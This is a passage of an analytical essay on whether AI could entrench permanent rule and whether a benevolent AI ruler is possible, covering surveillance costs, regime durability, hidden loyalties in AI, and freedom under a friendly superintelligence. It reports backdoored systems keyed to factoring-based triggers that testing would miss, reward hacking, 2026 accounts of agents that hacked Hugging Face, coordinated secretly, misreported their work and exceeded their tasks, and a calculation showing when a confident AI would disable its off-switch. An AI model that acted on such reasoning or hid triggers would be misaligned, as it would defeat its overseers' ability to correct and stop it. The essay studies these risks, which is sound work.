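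To prevent disruption, the institution would have to watch anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction or a rival institution. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a separate AI watches each person at all times. In 2022, chips with perhaps the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, roughly six times what the world economy produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be about 6 per cent of world output. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so cost might prevent such surveillance for only a decade or two.

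Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep acting faithfully, because they can't identify and rule out every way a system's values might change. They also worry about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

### How safe is safe enough

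A regime can seem secure for decades and still be unlikely to last for centuries. If it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 9,500. No historian could verify a risk that low, because nobody has thousands of years of records about comparable regimes.

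Lasting a million years would be harder still. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk that natural disasters destroy humanity or permanently wreck its civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of lasting a million years would again be only 37 per cent. The claim that such rule could last millions of years therefore depends on an AI civilisation being hardier than a human one. Finnveden and colleagues think it would be, because AI systems don't catch diseases or eat crops. They could run on nuclear power or stored energy while dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano blocked out the sun.

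A ruler would not need to be this secure at the beginning. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every 50 years, the chance of lasting forever is about 37 per cent, the same as the chance of lasting one century at a constant 1 per cent. If the risk halves every 20 years, the chance of lasting forever is about 67 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to improve its security gradually, using a few safe decades to prepare for a few safe centuries. Its subjects would therefore have their best chance of getting rid of it early on.

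### Facial recognition and protest in China

No government has handed its whole police force to AI, so the evidence comes from much more modest technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps local governments in China prevent unrest in their paper *AI-tocracy*. They compared 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of those contracts were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

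Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation. It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using local weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility help to predict whether unrest will break out in a prefecture.

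Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on it in prefectures whose police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. Where police combined the AI with high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest, and neither did AI that other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had bought. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

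The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest, a company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for commercial customers. Government spending on repression was helping to fund better AI, which could make repression easier.

This is a careful study, but its evidence is about local unrest, which is very different from the survival of a regime. The estimate for facial recognition alone is also imprecise, and in its basic form it is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. Beraja and colleagues say they don't interpret their findings as showing that China's stability rests mainly on AI. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from a peace research institute in Oslo, stresses how much the Party still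 relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which a fully automated regime would no longer need.

### What rulers can't find out

In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid lockdowns. For most of the pandemic, the government had given citizens a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or even leave home. In Henan province, officials had reportedly turned the codes of angry bank customers red to keep them away from a demonstration. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its restrictions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) interprets this as part of a cycle in which a government tightens automated controls until people revolt, then loosens them abruptly.

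A government that watches its people so closely may still fail to see such anger coming. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 suggestion that AI could turn the concentration of information, the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, into a decisive advantage. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) summarised their argument that officials manipulate any statistics that affect their careers, and that a machine that learns from bad data gives bad answers. Autocracies also have few critics who are free to point out the errors, so a biased system can keep making itself worse. For example, if an algorithm sends police to a district, they might make more arrests there, which would seem to confirm that the district was dangerous.

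Farrell admits that the three of them were making "plausibility claims" in a magazine essay. He thinks better evidence comes from the political scientist Eddie Yang, who used a Chinese company's real censorship model to score ten million posts from the social network Weibo. Citizens had already censored themselves, so the posts contained few examples of what they might write in a crisis. Training on many more such posts hardly improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary describes the same limitation in the AI tools that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use to remove posts.

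When people stay silent, they also can't tell who shares their views. As *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains, public information threatens an autocrat mainly when it shows citizens that others agree with them and might act with them. The blank sheets of paper showed people this without any written criticism that a censor could delete.

If Yang is right, a worldwide regime would have a problem that China doesn't, because it would have silenced the people whose uncensored posts improved its model. This reminded one of Farrell's readers of an old joke in which the Soviet Union conquers the world but leaves Finland capitalist so that it will know what things should cost.

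Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" because surveillance would flag too many innocent people. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Their conclusion is too strong, because the number of false alarms depends on the error rate. Flagging only people who fail three independent checks, each 99 per cent accurate, would leave about one innocent person flagged and still catch nearly all the real threats. But copies of the same AI would probably make the same mistakes, so they would not count as independent checks.

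A regime can survive without knowing what its people think. Cameras that enforced Iran's dress code did not prevent a huge uprising in January 2026. The government survived by shooting people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Poor information made East Germany's rulers vulnerable to surprise in 1989, but they fell partly because their forces did not fire on the crowds. A ruler whose machines would always fire could survive knowing much less about what people thought. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such a ruler would have little reason to censor anyone.

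Bad information could still lead a ruler into disastrous policies. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, models how this happens. In this model, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. AI advisers might be both loyal and competent, which would break this cycle, but only if the dictator let them give him bad news. Developers who feared him might well train the advisers to be agreeable.

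### Disloyal machines

An AI that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals. Error correction doesn't prevent this, since the change can happen while the computer is working perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting the systems in use and having unchanged copies supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, the governing institution could start several copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and compare their answers.

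Consulting an original copy of an AI system would get harder with time. After 500 years, the copy would need to be briefed on five centuries of events before it could judge anything, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting the copies help decide what other copies hear. If certain arguments still made the systems disagree, the institution could ban those arguments, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, where a completely stagnant society could survive, but only while it had no competitors.

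A system could also be disloyal from the start if an engineer had secretly trained it to obey someone else. Every copy would have the same hidden loyalty, so majority voting would be useless. Testers could run the system through thousands of simulated crises and still miss the disloyalty if it were triggered only by an input that is easy to recognise but almost impossible to produce. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the prime factors of a very large number. A computer can quickly multiply two huge primes, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the product to the primes, so an engineer could use them as a password that no test would find.

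Finnveden and colleagues suggest that supervisors could step in whenever a system receives an input unlike any in its tests, or examine its internal computations for signs of a hidden aim. They think an institution willing to pay enough would more likely than not eventually develop AGI transparent enough for this. A ruler who took power before then would have to trust machines he couldn't properly inspect.

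*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because secret police can't frighten a machine into obedience. They can't, but fear is an unreliable way to control people too. A dictator can also test ten thousand copies of an AI before deploying it and restore an earlier version later, which he can't do with a general. If testing works, AI will probably be easier to control than an army of humans, but if it fails, a whole army of AIs may disobey at once.

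### Resistance by other states

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 2000 that unipolarity, a world with only one great power, was the least durable arrangement. He argued that a dominant power takes on too many tasks abroad, and that weaker states build up their own strength or form alliances against it because they worry about its future behaviour, even if it is moderate now. Christopher Layne had predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010.

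William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American dominance would last. He thought the United States was so far ahead in every kind of power that arming or allying against it would demand too much of other states. Oceans also separated it from potential challengers, and a rising power in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours first. He expected no state to match America in any of the main elements of power for many decades.

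Both sides got something wrong. No great alliance against the United States had formed by 2010, and most rich countries were still its allies. But by around that time, China's factories were producing more than America's, much sooner than Wohlforth had expected.

The United States helped China to grow by trading with it and supporting its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. A dominant AI power might be less willing to let others grow, and could deny them advanced chips or sabotage their data centres. That would strengthen Wohlforth's point about the difficulty of balancing, but also Waltz's point about fear. Much would depend on whether other states still had their own armies, factories and nuclear weapons. Under hegemony they would, and they could still balance for as long as they were able to catch up, but a singleton would by definition prevent them from catching up.

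Forethought suggests that the distribution of power could also become permanent if defenders could always beat attackers. But this advantage might preserve several independent states as easily as one ruler. One Forethought reader objects that rival immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight until natural selection determined which survived, leaving nobody's values secure.

### Which rulers would last longest

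Resistance by other states could threaten any ruler. The other dangers depend on who or what is ruling.

| | AI system | Party-state | Single leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing values | Possible whenever it learns | Likely as generations of officials change | The leader may have a change of heart |
| Hidden loyalties | Could affect every copy at once | Common among officials, and possible in their machines | Very dangerous, since few people check the machines |
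| Succession | Arises when a new model replaces the old one | Recurs with each change of leadership | Severe, unless the leader stops ageing |
| Poor information | No frightened officials, but subjects still hide their views | Severe | Severe, especially if advisers fear the leader |

An AI system that had kept its original values and had no hidden flaws would probably last longest. It could avoid the risk of succession by never upgrading itself, as long as nobody else built a better one.

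A leader who never aged would avoid a succession, but ambitious subordinates would have a new reason to remove him, because they could no longer wait for him to die. The leader might also change his mind, as Mikhail Gorbachev did about how to run the Soviet Union. Forethought thinks people may one day be able to prevent this by editing their own beliefs, which would let a fanatic make his certainty permanent.

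A party-state has nearly all the weaknesses of human rule, but it can remove many of them by automating. Replacing officials with machines leaves fewer people who might lie to the leadership or join a coup, though the machines may have hidden flaws. The change would take years, during which the party would still depend on officers who could see that they would soon be unnecessary. That might be the most dangerous period for the regime and the best opportunity for anyone who wanted to stop it.

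### Why a bad start would matter more

A regime with a constant 1 per cent yearly risk of collapse lasts 100 years on average. If the yearly risk is 1 in 9,500, it lasts 9,500 years on average, so any cruelty in the original settlement lasts 95 times as long. The settlement might also contain mistakes that nobody recognises yet. If the strongest empire of 1750 had been able to make its laws permanent, it would have made slavery permanent, and a ruler who suppressed unsettling arguments would have suppressed the case for abolition.

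Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist coups, invasions and accidents but still let its values change through democratic votes or moral reflection. The country that lost its islands would benefit from this only if its people had a vote, or if the voters cared about them. Otherwise, its people would have to outlast the regime. A child born there the day the islands fell, who lived to 80, would have about a 55 per cent chance of seeing the regime collapse if the yearly risk of collapse were 1 per cent, but less than a 1 per cent chance if that risk were 1 in 9,500.

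## Whether rule by an AI system could be benign

People who can't expect to outlast a ruler have to hope for a good one, and an AI system might govern better than any human. Suppose a superintelligent AI took charge of both countries in the island dispute. It would have no relatives to enrich and no election to win. It could read every treaty and colonial map, listen to everyone who lived on the islands, and give a judgment that neither side had reason to think biased. It could also enforce that judgment. Countries often reject a compromise because they expect the other side to break it after growing stronger. An AI more powerful than both countries would remove that fear, so both could stop buying submarines.

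Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve larger problems of this kind. It could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or stop a small elite from using a powerful new technology to seize enormous resources. It could also change the rules of competition if competition were pushing life towards something dreadful. But a democratic world republic could do all this too. The case for an AI ruler in particular is that it might be cleverer, fairer and less greedy than human officials.

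### An AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described what such a ruler might look like. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would avoid anything a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its goals. It would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

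Goertzel doesn't much like the idea. He calls it odious, but says the same of government, which he still prefers to rule by armed gangs. His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt technological progress.
2. Small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill.
3. Humans are becoming less able to monitor dangerous technology and stop it in time.
4. A nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself far beyond human understanding.
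5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

A temporary guardian would give people time to work out what kind of future they wanted. (*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a later version of the proposal, also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.)

The first three premises are reasons to want a global protector, but they don't show that this one would be benign. The fourth is the most doubtful. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel's design avoids one of those problems, because the nanny mustn't rapidly increase its own intelligence, so its goals don't have to survive that kind of change. But it would still have to predict what billions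 of people would oppose, and its goals would have to give weight to that opposition.

Goertzel also argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and needn't apply to a machine. He is probably right that an AI could lack vanity and greed, but it could still have reason to suppress opponents. An opposition movement with good engineers and encrypted phones might build something that threatened the nanny's work. Because its goals require it to prevent that, the nanny could crush the movement without any ill will.

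### Whether a smarter ruler would be a better one

This would matter less if intelligence brought good morals with it. Some people think it does, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. The philosopher Leonard Dung reports this argument in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) but rejects its conclusion. The evidence is rather weak. Many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish friends, which gave them reasons to oppose Hitler unrelated to their intelligence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, campaigned for the Nazis against "Jewish physics". More than half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates.

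Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In his example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Dung defends the thesis by distinguishing moral understanding from moral motivation. The paperclip maker might write the best ethics papers in history and be able to reconsider its goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since doing so would probably mean fewer paperclips.

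Humans do change their goals, though. Dung replies that they don't revise basic drives such as eating and breathing, and that an AI's final goal may be like one of those. This isn't fully convincing, because hunger strikers do override the drive to eat. He argues more convincingly that humans and AI systems are very different, and that intelligence might be separate from goals in one but not in the other.

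*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a complete separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and is therefore full of values from the start. That seems right about animals, but an animal's values are its own and can be bad for others, as a tiger's are for deer.

The philosophical route to a moral superintelligence, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, needs three claims:

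- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- It is possible to know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what was right and would be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower because, according to Dung, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

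Even then, the argument may not work. A professor of ethics might explain perfectly why cruelty is wrong and be cruel anyway. Internalists can accept that such people exist and say that the professor is only using the words, without sincerely judging cruelty to be wrong. In the same way, an AI that called killing wrong and then killed everyone wouldn't refute internalism. On the internalist view, it would lack the kind of moral judgment that motivates, however much else it knew.

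An AI ruler that followed objective moral truth would be good, but it might still horrify the people who built it. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Those values might, for example, require rich countries to give most of their wealth to poor ones.

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways intelligence might lead to kindness: the system might benefit from being kind, it might keep a benevolent disposition as it grew more capable, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They think each is either insufficient or unlikely unless someone deliberately designs for it. The first looks especially weak for a ruler, because being kind to people benefits you when they can help or hurt you, and a singleton's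 subjects could do little of either.

### Giving the machine its aims

A benign AI ruler would probably have to be benign by design. Developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for doing well. Dung notes that such systems can become very good at earning almost any reward, including one that doesn't match what the developers wanted. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Similarly, a government rewarded for reducing recorded crime could record less of it. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce general skill in the real world. If it couldn't, a superintelligence's possible goals would be somewhat more limited.

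Events in 2026 gave a mixed picture of how well developers can control their systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a very hard cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had gathered on a secret message board and that roughly 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI asked the groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their findings don't show how common such behaviour is.

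In September, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks (Apexa Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was also better at completing complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the company's difficulty in training an agent to persist through obstacles without exceeding its limits.

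The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

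This counts against assuming that developers can give an AI ruler the aims they intend. One of the world's leading AI companies wanted its agents to stay within their limits, but they didn't, and a more capable model was less obedient. But none of these systems was a superintelligence or had been trained to govern, and breaking rules to finish a task is different from wanting to harm people. The company also caught the faults in GPT-6.1 before releasing it, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score suggests that training can fix some of this behaviour.

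An AI ruler would have to meet a much higher standard than an office assistant. Even if a test found no violations in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a ruler that made a million decisions a day would exceed its limits about 3,000 times a day.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it always obeyed them. For example, a king in 1700 who gained command of a modern hospital might have ordered the doctors to perfect bloodletting.

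### Whose aims they would be

One answer, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, is to have the AI work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were better people. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that this treats moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding that more knowledge and time to think would clear up.

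The island dispute shows why that might be wrong. More knowledge could establish whose fishermen arrived first, but not whether arriving first gives a country a right to the islands, or whether the wishes of the present inhabitants matter more. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this, since the AI is supposed to act on people's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree. But then the AI might not settle the disputes for which people most want an impartial judge.

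Goertzel's AI nanny would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans opposed. That wouldn't do much to protect a country of thirty million, because it has less than 0.4 per cent of the world's population. If the nanny gave the country's islands to a neighbour to keep the peace, most of humanity might not object. Minorities would still need rights, and somebody would have to decide what those rights were before the AI took over.

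The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold say in *Living with artificial intelligence* that, for safety, we would want machines that are better than us ethically as well as cognitively. But such machines might then have to police our values, so we would be giving up autonomy for safety. If the AI thought eating meat was a serious wrong, for example, it might not let voters overrule it.

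### The kind master and the well-kept pet

Suppose the builders solved all of this, and the AI really did care about everybody. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that its subjects still wouldn't be free. He starts from a remark made in 1970 by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument like this:

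1. We should want to be free.
2. Wanting freedom means wanting to avoid domination by anyone or anything.
3. A friendly super-AI would dominate us, so wanting to avoid domination means wanting no such AI to exist.
4. So we should hope that nobody ever builds one.

The second premise depends on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense if the person subjected to it has no control over it, even if it is neither random nor cruel. A well-run democracy can tax people without dominating them, because they can challenge the tax in public and vote the government out.

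Most people would say that an enslaved woman is not free even if her master never beats her and lets her spend her days as she likes. She has to watch his moods, and her life could change completely if he lost money at cards. This suggests that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. Sparrow expects something similar under a friendly superintelligence. People would try to please it in case it turned against them, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

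Sparrow relies more on pets, which seem a less reliable test. A dog free to roam a comfortable house depends entirely on its owner, but few people think the owner wrongs it. This may be because a dog couldn't run its own life in a city, whereas the enslaved woman could run hers. Humans under a superintelligence would be much less intelligent than their master, like the dog, but able to run their own lives, like the woman. If domination is bad because those subject to it could run their own lives, the woman is the better comparison and Sparrow's argument still holds.

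The third premise is that a friendly AI would dominate us even if it never harmed anyone. Sparrow rejects the objection that power which always serves our interests isn't arbitrary, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He doesn't think it would be enough for the AI to ask people what they wanted and do it, as an executive carries out the wishes of a legislature. Power has to be "hostage to reason", so that citizens who aren't convinced by a government's reasons can stop it and in the end overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI.

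The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us. The enslaved woman worries that her master might change, but if he were like this AI, she could object only to her inferior status. Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. By his test, people might be free under an AI whose design made such a desire impossible, though he doubts that anyone could build one or that it would count as a genuine agent. Luck answers the last point well by noting that most people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

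### Luck's reply

Luck applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good God could also interfere in human lives without permission, and nobody could remove God from power. So if the argument works, it seems that we should not want God to exist either. Luck looks for a difference between God and a friendly AI that would block this conclusion, and doesn't find one.

Luck therefore accepts that a friendly AI would dominate us and rejects the first premise instead. He suggests that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. In his example, humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests lets this happen, while one that could act against them steps in. Luck thinks the future in which the AI steps in is better, although humans are less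 free in it.

The comparison with God will not persuade everyone. The writer Christopher Hitchens called heaven a "celestial North Korea" and was glad not to believe in it. The example of the aliens also damages Sparrow's argument less than it seems to. It shows that somebody should be able to stop an atrocity, but whoever does so can still be answerable to others, as a police force that stops a murder is answerable to courts and voters. Luck needs a case in which nobody answerable could step in, which is why all of humanity has to turn bad at once in the example.

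Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children. But children eventually stop being subject to their parents, whereas Goertzel's AI nanny is supposed to hand over control to a more intelligent nanny after 200 years.

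Luck's strongest point may be that freedom comes in degrees. The country of thirty million isn't free from domination now, because its neighbour can threaten it whenever it likes. A friendly AI might protect it from the neighbour while having far more power over both. Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. Sparrow seems right that a friendly AI ruler would dominate its subjects, but that alone doesn't make it worse than every alternative. A country that expected to lose its islands or be defeated in a war might reasonably accept AI rule.

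Whether rule by an AI system was benign would depend on the AI interfering only for the right reasons, and the AI itself would judge whether it did. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind of ruler.

### Limits, exits and off-switches

If domination consists of power that nobody can check, a constitution would protect people from domination by an AI only if they could enforce it. Constitutional bans on, say, reading private letters or closing newspapers work because people refuse to help a ruler break them. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court, which has no army, ordered Richard Nixon to hand over the White House tapes. He obeyed, and about two weeks later he resigned because Congress was about to remove him. An AI that ran the army, the prisons and the power stations wouldn't need anyone's help. It might well keep to its constitution, but its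 subjects would have no way to make it do so.

Dividing power among several AIs might work better, with one governing, another judging and a third controlling the weapons. But people would then depend on the AIs not conspiring with one another. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found one another even though OpenAI had set them to work independently.

A right to leave gives people some hold over their ruler, but much less if the ruler controls everywhere they could go. An AI ruler could set aside territories where it promised not to interfere, and life there might be pleasant, but it could take them back. To escape it, people would need a place beyond its power, such as an independent space colony. Bostrom points out that if there were such colonies within reach, a world government on Earth wouldn't count as a singleton.

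An off-switch comes closest to meeting Sparrow's demand, since people who could really use one could end the AI's rule. They might not dare to if hospitals and food supplies depended on the AI, as in RAND's scenario of an AI coup. The AI might also stop them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested keeping AI systems uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose an AI thinks that a policy has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected benefit is:

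0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets people stop it, and they judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, the expected benefit is:

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5

So it should leave the switch alone. But if the AI becomes 99 per cent sure that the policy is good, going ahead is worth 9.8, and letting people decide is worth only 9.4. It would then estimate that disabling the switch does more good. An AI that understood the world much better than people do would often be that sure, so this reason to accept an off-switch gets weaker as the AI gets smarter. Its builders would have to give it some other reason, such as valuing human control for its own sake.

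Somebody would also have to control the switch. Goertzel says the nanny's developers might secretly make it obey only them. He thinks the fear that others would capture and torture them for the password might deter them, and he would reduce the risk by having an open, international and democratic community build the nanny. If a government or a company built it alone, the country of thirty million would have to worry about the people with the password as well as the machine.

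## Whether a state with such power would be benevolent

If a government controlled the dominant AI, a country of thirty million people could at least look at how powerful governments have behaved before. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, more than fifty years after defeating it. The United States occupied Japan in 1945 and within a few years was helping it recover. Scholars of international relations have argued for half a century about why some leading states behave better than others, and many of their answers depend on the leading state needing something from the rest.

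### Paying for what everyone uses

The economist Charles Kindleberger began much of this argument in 1973 with a book about the Great Depression. He thought the slump was so deep and long because the world had no benevolent hegemon. *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, by Eichengreen and DeLong, describes such a hegemon as a dominant economy able and willing to take the interests of smaller powers into account. It would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else was buying, lent money abroad during slumps and rescued banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which could, raised its tariffs in 1930 instead. A banking crisis that began in Vienna in 1931 spread to Berlin, London and New York.

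Economic stability is a public good, which countries enjoy whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose that stopping a panic costs 10 and brings the world benefits of 40, which countries share in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with a tenth of the world economy gets only 4, so it won't pay 10. A country with 40 per cent gets 16, so it comes out 6 ahead even if it pays the whole bill. It therefore has a reason to stop the panic even if it doesn't care about the other countries, which get 24 without paying.

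Hegemonic stability theory is the idea that an open world economy needs one dominant power. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes two strands of it. In one, a benevolent leader pays for the public good itself, and in the other, a coercive leader makes others contribute. In the example, a coercive leader might collect 6 of the 10 from everyone else, and they would still be 18 better off. But a state that can collect 6 may also be able to collect 30, and nothing in the theory explains why it would stop at 6.

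Snidal also used simple models to show that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off, and the gains more fairly shared, if other countries can act together. Three countries with a fifth of the world economy each would together gain 24 from stopping the panic, and could split the cost of 10 if they trusted one another to pay. The theory covers only things that everyone can enjoy at once, so it doesn't apply to the disputed islands.

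### Why a winner might restrain itself

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks what a state does with the power it gains by winning a great war. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or try to build an order that they will accept. Building such an order means giving up some immediate gains, but the order may outlast the winner's strength. To get weaker states to agree, the winner has to convince them that it will neither exploit nor abandon them. It can do this by joining institutions that also limit its own actions.

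Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election expects to lose some arguments about taxes but keep its freedom, and it can win next time. He thinks democracies can make this kind of bargain more convincingly because foreigners can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. In 1815 Britain and its allies discussed a general security guarantee, but it failed mainly because the states couldn't bind themselves. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended heavily on Tsar Alexander I's personal and rather eccentric views.

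Ikenberry also expects weaker states to want such a bargain more when the winner is far ahead of them. That seems right, but a winner far enough ahead may no longer want one itself. Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, model a related problem, in which the world's largest economy decides whether trade will follow agreed rules or depend on bargaining power. If it is much larger than everyone else, it may keep the rules because small countries might otherwise refuse to trade, expecting it to exploit them. If it is less dominant, it may keep the rules because it expects to be overtaken and would then want the rules to protect it.

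A much simplified version of the model shows how far the second reason depends on the leader's fear of losing its place. Suppose that breaking the rules gains the leader 1 unit a year while it leads and costs it 1 unit a year after it has lost the lead. Assume also that the rules last unless it breaks them, that broken rules stay broken, and that a lost lead never returns. If the leader values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's, it does better to keep the rules only if:

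0.95 × *p* ÷ 0.05 > 1

Here *p* is the leader's chance of losing the lead in any year, and it would have to be above about 5.3 per cent. If *p* were only 1 in 9,500, the yearly risk at which a regime has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the harm to the leader from losing the protection of the rules would have to be 500 times its gain from breaking them.

Carvalho and colleagues also consider a leader that can prolong its dominance by abandoning the rules. It may still follow them, since abandoning them would make its eventual fall more painful. A state that expected AI to keep it dominant permanently wouldn't have that reason to follow them.

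### The United States after 1945

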